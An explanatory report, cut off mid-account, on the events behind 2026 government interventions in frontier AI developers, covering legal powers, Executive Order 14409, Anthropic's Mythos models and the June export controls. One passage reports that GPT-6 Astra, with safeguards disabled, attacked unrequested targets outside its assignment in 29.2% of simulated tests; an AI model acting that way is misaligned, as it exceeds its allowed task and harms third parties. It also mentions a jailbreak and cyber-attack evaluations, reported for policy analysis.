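# Which events lead governments to intervene in frontier AI companies

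## What counts as government intervention, and what powers do governments have?

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Until recently, these companies decided almost alone what to train and when to release it, while governments collected voluntary pledges and set up small testing institutes. In 2026, governments began to act against particular companies and models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its newest models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes these events.

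An intervention is any act by which a public authority changes, or formally tries to change, what a developer does. A trigger is an event that precedes an intervention and was a reason for it, according to the authority or good evidence. Timing alone can't identify a trigger, because so much happened in frontier AI during 2026 that some alarming event precedes almost any official act.

### A scale of severity

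Interventions differ mainly in how much of the decision the developer keeps. Seven steps cover the range.

1. Public statement. An official declares what companies ought to do. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, said on television in October 2026 that developers must test their products before release, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.
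2. Inquiry. An authority starts to investigate. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several AI companies in 2026, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) records.
3. Informal request. An authority asks for something that it has no legal power to demand. The Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as reported by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
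4. Binding demand for information. Refusal now carries a legal penalty. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to report on their investments and partnerships.
5. Condition on release. The developer may supply the model, but only on the authority's terms. On 26 June 2026 Commerce let Anthropic supply one of the two restricted models to a list of "trusted partners" without a licence.
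6. Suspension. The model or service stops. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks.
7. Compelled supply or takeover. The state makes a company produce for it, or runs the company itself. The classic American example comes from steel: in April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

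A public statement counts as an intervention only if it causes a developer to change course. An intervention's practical effect can also differ from its legal form. Commerce's June letter was formally a licence requirement, which would put it at step five, but it made two models unavailable, which is step six. An intervention is better classified by its effect, with its legal form noted alongside.

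Threats blur the lower steps too. A request from a body without powers carries more weight when its members hold powers in other roles. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is also a senior Pentagon official. In October, he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

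### American powers

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes. Federal officials therefore work with statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, and they have not settled which ones apply. On 4 November, Michael promised that the government would lay out all the relevant laws "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The government does not appear to have published such a list by the start of December.

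Export controls have had the largest effect so far. The Commerce Department holds this power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually acts against a single company by sending an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for a given transaction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, as a former government legal adviser explained in Just Security. The letter to Anthropic cited two grounds, according to Mondaq. One allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Neither ground requires Commerce to show that harm has already happened. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions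 under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court.

It is unclear whether this power covers hosted AI models. Users send text to a data centre and get text back, while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, stay there. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that this counts as an "export" or a "release" under the regulations, since Commerce itself has said that potential access alone is not a release. The essay suggests that Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also calls the authority unsettled, and names the rules on arms traffic and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as other laws an administration might try.

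The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives powers to the president, who delegates them to departments. Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers when it judges this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence. A separate section lets the government demand information. The Biden administration relied on the act in an October 2023 order that required developers to report on training runs above a compute threshold, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The act is the closest American law comes to letting the government force a company to supply something, but it is awkward to apply to AI. Commerce's rules let a company turn down a priority order for something it does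 not already supply, and a developer could argue that this covers a model without its usual safeguards. Congress also grants most of the act's powers only for fixed terms.

When the government designates a company a supply-chain risk, it acts as a customer. Under one statute, the defence secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems after finding in writing that an adversary might sabotage or subvert the system through that supplier and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A second statute gives civilian agencies a similar power. Neither statute compels the supplier to do anything, but the threat of losing business from the government and its contractors can be enough to make it comply. Michael sought this designation for Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부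 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*. Such a refusal is quite different from the sabotage that Congress had in mind.

The FTC polices unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it must show a material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers. To prove unfairness, it must show substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It can demand documents and testimony before proving either, and can order a company to stop once it has proved a violation. In settlements, it has also made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

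The FTC's power to act against deception also gives some force to promises that look unenforceable. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The companies have since undertaken to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to convene their board committees by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). If a company advertised such safeguards to customers but did not have them, the FTC could bring a fairly ordinary deception case.

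Congressional committees can subpoena testimony and documents. They need a valid legislative purpose, which courts read broadly, and they can hold a company in contempt if it refuses, although enforcement then depends on the Justice Department or a judge. A subpoena cannot stop a training run. The majority party controls the subpoena power, and minority members can usually only write letters. Democrats will gain this power in January 2027, when they take control of both houses after the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has already joked about how many subpoenas there will be.

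State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer-protection laws through investigative demands, injunctions and penalties. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also supervise charities. In 2025 they used that authority to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI, which a nonprofit then controlled, before letting it restructure. Some attorneys general can also enforce newer statutes that impose duties specific to frontier models. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie lists California's act, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027; and an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits from 2028. California officials want to go further and in November proposed ways for the state to respond to AI emergencies, according to Varona (2026),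 in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

Governments can also prosecute AI companies under criminal law. The Justice Department announced a task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI, and prosecutors are to notify the task force before seeking charges if it asks them to, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors would need to identify a specific offence and, usually, prove intent, which is hard when a company's software did something that nobody there wanted.

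### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Unlike the United States, the EU has a general statute, the AI Act, that grants powers over frontier models. The European Commission holds these powers and exercises them through its AI Office. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

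| AI Act | What the Commission must have | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | A stated legal basis and purpose for the request | Documents and other information needed to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Insufficient information under Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model for evaluation, including source code |
| Article 93 | Necessity; for risk mitigation, a serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation | Steps to comply, risk mitigation, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
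| Article 101 | An intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal under the articles above | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 93 reaches the sixth step of the scale. It is slower to use than an is-informed letter because the Commission will normally gather information and evaluate the model first, and because the Court of Justice can review its decisions. But a provider can read in advance what might lead to a recall of its model.

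National data protection authorities can move faster. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they can limit or ban unlawful processing of personal data and, in urgent cases, impose provisional measures for up to three months. They can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. None of these powers concerns dangerous capabilities. An authority must find a fault in how the company handles personal data, which is usually easy with a chatbot trained on much of the public internet.

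The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests many of the leading models by agreement with developers and cannot demand access. Ministers can block or unwind certain company takeovers on national security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, and the information commissioner has data protection powers similar to those of EU regulators. For the most part, ministers who wanted a developer to delay a model on safety grounds would have to request it because they could not order it.

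China comes closest to licensing. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is legally a filing, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept it before launch, so it works as a permit. Officials can inspect a provider, require it to explain its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend the service. They do not need to show the kind of danger that Western governments discuss as frontier risk, since much of the assessment concerns forbidden content. The measures do not cover research or internal use that never reaches the public, which is a large gap if the concern is what a model does before release.

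### Why a US president cannot create a licensing duty alone

Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted less than two months. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Under that rule, which still applies, a president can instruct federal agencies but needs a statute to place new duties on private companies. For example, Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It imposes nothing on private parties, and only Congress can change the statutory definition, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out.

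Executive Order 14409, the June order that set up a government review of the most capable models, is voluntary for the same reason. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the administration could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without an existing or new statute, and courts would have stopped any attempt immediately. Mark and Scher (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*, based on the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency's power over matters of great economic and political weight. The doctrine is meant to prevent agencies from stretching an old law to cover a whole new industry. Members of Congress have proposed bills with mandatory audits, evaluations before deployment and shutdown powers, but Tam reports that none has become law.

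The limit rules out a general duty on every developer to obtain permission, but leaves room for an order to one company under an existing statute. In June 2026, Commerce had no power to license the domestic release of AI models. It could restrict foreign access, and because Anthropic could not separate its foreign and American users, doing so also cut off Americans. Voluntary schemes can also become mandatory in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the June review a "de facto" licensing system, and by mid-October the government had still not published the framework behind it. Companies might comply with such a scheme out of fear, but Just Security argues that the largest developers also benefit from a process that marks them as trusted partners and excludes smaller rivals.

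### Constitutional objections to approval rules

A statute would resolve the objection about presidential power, but a First Amendment objection would remain. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially skeptical of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before publication.

Whether an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not weights, which are machine instructions that nobody reads. They would treat a model's output as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that the protection is strong.

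On that assumption, a licensing scheme is lawful only with safeguards: clear standards for approval and refusal, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. How strictly a court reviews the scheme then depends on what the regulator tests for. A rule that ignores the content of speech need only be substantially related to an important government interest. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on content, so the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is far harder to satisfy. Mark and Scher think an approval rule could still pass. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to forbid certain help to terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. The analogy is reasonable for weapons but weaker for the risk that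 humans might lose control of AI, which they concede some judges may find too abstract.

They are less hopeful about secrecy rules for AI research. A court would treat these rules as a classic prior restraint and require proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage, the test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

Critics apply the same principles to the powers already in use. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can pull a model from the market without meeting a threshold, publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal, and that a future president could use this power against a company whose chatbot is "too woke". The essay overstates the point in one respect, since the June letter did cite statutory grounds and a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Its substance is hard to fault, however, because an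 unpublished letter to a single company falls well short on nearly all of the four safeguards that a licensing law would need. Informal pressure is also limited by *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress speech. To rely on that ruling, a developer would have to prove the coercion and be willing to fight its regulator.

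### What it takes to show that an event was the trigger

Four kinds of evidence help determine whether an event caused an intervention: the timing, the authority's stated reason, independent reporting on its motives, and comparison with a similar event after which the authority did nothing. The June order to Anthropic shows why one or two of these are seldom enough.

Timing alone doesn't show what triggered the order. It came ten days after Executive Order 14409, and it also followed another US company's warning to officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. A senior administration official gave a different explanation, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If that is right, the trigger was the company's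 conduct after the warning, and a more accommodating developer whose models had the same flaw might have kept them online. Officials have their own reasons to prefer one explanation to another, so a stated reason needs support from people with no stake in it. Little such support was available in June. The government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security examined the legal basis, and early accounts relied on unnamed officials and the company itself.

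The comparison case, in which a similar event led to no intervention, is the hardest to find and the most informative. Reddie reports that Anthropic maintained the jailbreak also worked on models that had been on sale for months. If so, the same weakness had existed for months without an export control, and the jailbreak alone cannot explain the order. But the claim comes from the restricted company, and it doesn't establish whether officials knew about the older models. A useful comparison needs some evidence that the authority knew about the event and chose not to act, because an event that officials never noticed is a poor test of how they respond.

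## Does fast capability growth by itself bring a government in?

The evidence so far suggests that fast capability growth does not by itself bring a government in. AI models have improved quickly for years, and no government is known to have halted one merely for being more capable than the last. Officials stepped in during 2026 because of a specific ability, that of finding and exploiting software security flaws.

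"Capability growth" can mean rising scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, a demonstrated ability to do something dangerous, or AI that speeds up AI research. The US government has acted in response to dangerous cyber ability, but has done very little in response to general scores and almost nothing in response to automated AI research.

### General progress

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. American policy loosened over much of the same period. Weeks after President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's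 heavy hand* (2026).

Sharper jumps in capability have had no more effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and the foundation recorded 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. No government appears to have cited this jump as a reason to act. A score like this gives officials little basis for acting, since it doesn't show who is likely to be harmed or which law a regulator could apply.

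The European Union is a partial exception. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer can therefore face these duties because its model is generally capable, before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. But legislators wrote this rule in advance for a whole class of models, not in response to a sudden gain in capability.

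### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before other developers had similar models.

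*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), provides an independent check using two kinds of test. In one kind, capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a system to retrieve something hidden there. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

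The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks over many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

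This was a real advance, but the range had no defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems.

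The AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the same model later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It pointed out that large gains can come without a new model release. A government review held only before a model's first release would miss such gains.

### From a bank meeting to an executive order

The same day, 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to the Treasury and warned them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting, who said Powell's presence pointed to concern about the financial system rather than to the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank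 CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, later confirmed the meeting on television.

Other governments took similar steps. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a meeting of its own. By early May, the EU was in contact with Anthropic about testing European banks for weaknesses, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026).

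Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before announcing it, and AISI had not yet published its results when Bessent and Powell met the bankers. American officials therefore seem to have acted largely on Anthropic's account of the model. Their first step was aimed at the banks and placed no demand on Anthropic, so it is not an intervention in the sense used here.

It is less clear who decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public. Hassett said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the release until officials had "figured everything out". Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* attributes the decision to Anthropic, which based it on internal tests. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic chose to restrict the model and then agreed with officials on how long to do so. Officials did later block one attempt to widen access.

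Within a month, the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The next day, Hassett said that an executive order might put future models that create vulnerabilities through a process to prove they are safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

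Trump was then due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. The draft would have let companies submit models for government testing up to 90 days before release, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, according to Fortune (2026). Trump said the text could get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had just spoken with his adviser David Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk. On 2 June, he signed a version that cut the limit to 30 days. Sacks dropped his opposition after that change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

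There appears to have been no new demonstration of danger between the two dates. Mythos Preview's abilities help explain why the president was given an order to sign, but lobbying and bargaining better explain why he signed it in June and why the review shrank by two-thirds.

The evidence that Mythos Preview triggered the order is fairly strong. The order came eight weeks after the announcement, Hassett connected the two on the record, and *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) also traces the plans to the model. But one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said the White House was already working on a separate plan for testing AI used by government bodies before Mythos. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, also names OpenAI's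 GPT-5.5-Cyber as a catalyst alongside Mythos. The trigger was probably a dangerous ability that several models were about to share, which the government could not ignore after Mythos Preview.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of the order concerns defence against attacks that use AI. For example, it sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The provisions on frontier developers are all in section 3, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full.

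- Agencies must build a classified benchmarking process that measures models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of government systems, decides which models qualify.
- Developers may ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" for early access.
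- Nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30-day window ends when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. Press reports often describe the window as a month before public release.

The threshold also depends entirely on cyber ability. A model would not be covered just because it could help design a pathogen or do most of an AI researcher's job. When Trump signed the order, the White House stressed that it was narrow, saying "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

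Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but warned that the NSA director's freedom to choose which models qualify could be used against companies in dispute with the government. The Brennan Center doubted that agencies could do the work, because the administration had cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified possible gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

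### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said on 3 August that they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials presented the framework to these companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia.

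The administration chose not to publish the framework. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but does not say whether the framework is classified. The official conceded that the document was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right pressed for publication in September. Conner points out that, without the text, it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

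The known details come from people the White House briefed. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

If these reports are right, the American test now includes general capability, but only alongside a security risk. The test also excludes open models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to run. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that this leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A rule based only on capability would treat equally capable open and closed models alike. The exclusion may exist simply because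 the scheme is voluntary, and American officials cannot expect a Chinese company to submit a model for review.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June. At the government's request, it released them that day only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" for users. According to RANE (2026), the company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. On 8 July, twelve days after the planned launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

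This was legally an informal request, but it worked as a condition on release. Officials had seen GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch, and the law firm HSF Kramer cites reports that they wanted access limited while they evaluated security concerns. The government does not appear to have published any test result or stated what the model could do that its predecessors could not. Capability is a plausible trigger, but the evidence is weaker than for Mythos Preview.

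A rival explanation is the threat of export controls. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used them to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that those controls are now an implicit threat to every frontier release. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also describes the arrangement as de facto licensing, which suggests that the charge is not just partisan.

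The design of the review adds to the pressure on developers. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that because the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. A developer might instead decline and bet that the government won't escalate, but Reddy finds this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

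The licensing label fits the GPT-5.6 episode well, since OpenAI delayed the model's launch at officials' request until they agreed to it. It is less clear that the label fits the framework, which agencies finished five weeks later. No developer is known to have refused a review under it, so the consequences of refusing can only be guessed. The order also has no rule for what happens if 30 days pass without agreement. The Brennan Center thinks a developer could then legally release its model, but would risk legal and financial retaliation.

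### Similar abilities, different responses

AISI gave GPT-5.5 the same test, and it finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's initial result. Yet officials do not appear to have asked OpenAI to hold the model back. This may be partly because Mythos Preview had already alarmed them, and they were drafting a general response by the time they had a second model to consider.

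GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with the view that dangerous capabilities are enough to bring a government in. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Astra reaching "Critical", the top level on its own cyber risk scale. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

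Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, so by the company's own measure it is more dangerous than GPT-5.6. But the US government does not appear to have publicly ordered or requested a delay. Officials in at least one government knew what the model could do, because the UK's AISI had tested a pre-release version, but AISI has no power to delay a release. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, from the earlier series, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

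As far as the public record shows, OpenAI's own limits came first. American officials may have decided that those limits already dealt with the danger. Or OpenAI may have adopted them because it had seen the government act in June and expected it to act again. It is also unclear whether officials reviewed Astra privately under the August framework, so the absence of an order is only weak evidence that the government did not intervene.

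Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview before any authority required it to. If developers routinely limit their most dangerous models themselves, few cases will show what a government would do about dangerous ability alone.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers now report that their models do a growing share of the work of building new ones. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Some laboratory leaders called for a slower pace.

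No government appears to have restricted a developer on this ground. The order of 2 June does not address automated research, and its threshold would not detect it. The closest American rule is probably in California's frontier AI act, which requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This rule covers internal use, where automated research happens, but it is a standing reporting duty and gives the state no power to slow the research.

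The August framework might affect automated research by accident. Axios reports that during the 30-day review "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who would then be less able to use their newest model to build its successor. The framework's rules on secure storage and access logs suggest that officials were worried about theft or leaks. The restriction would also come late in development, after much of the internal use had already happened.

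Automated research, like general benchmark scores, is hard to act on because the danger lies in what later models might do, while governments' existing powers mostly require a current product or threat. Officials also depend on developers for nearly all the evidence.

### Making capability a trigger in law

The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary review mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans.

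| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for covered models |
| Abilities reviewed | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| When review happens | Before release to other trusted partners | Before first release, and before deployment after substantial modification |
| Length | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
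| Effect of the findings | No stated power to delay release | Deployment generally depends on following NSA recommendations |
| If the government is late | No rule | The developer may deploy |

The bill would fix two of the order's weaknesses. It would cover a model that improves substantially after its first release, as Mythos Preview did, and it would clear a model by default if its review overruns. Officials could then no longer block a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous one through.

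Even so, the bill would not make fast progress alone a trigger. The NSA would look for abilities that could help someone carry out a serious attack, and the bill's reported terms do not mention automated AI research. The bill would also have an intelligence agency run the review, while the rival FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian control.

Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His bill went to the House committees on Intelligence and on Energy and Commerce. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

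## Why did the US government force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by that night nobody could use either model. The day before, Amazon had told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Amazon's warning best explains the timing of the order, but it doesn't explain why officials went so far. The most likely reason is that Anthropic did not take the models down when officials asked. Anthropic was also on bad terms with much of the administration, which probably made a settlement harder, although there isn't enough evidence to isolate that effect.

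Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The case is unusually well documented because the letter leaked, both sides gave detailed accounts, and a senior official later answered questions about it in Congress. But the hour-by-hour account comes mostly from unnamed people, nearly all of whom stood to benefit from one version of it.

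### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of companies in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public model, has safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

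Officials knew the release was coming. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic gave notice of the release several times and that the government did not object. Anthropic has also made the stronger claim that it had the government's explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, but no document proving this appears to be public. No law required approval, and agencies had not yet designed the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

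Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within two days of the release, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about another subject, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the government's response to Mythos since the spring, and the two men spoke the same day. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a request for feedback. If so, officials were looking for faults in Fable 5 before Amazon reported one.

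Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, though GeekWire, citing the same reporting, counts Amazon among the five. The other companies' names and what they said do not appear to be public.

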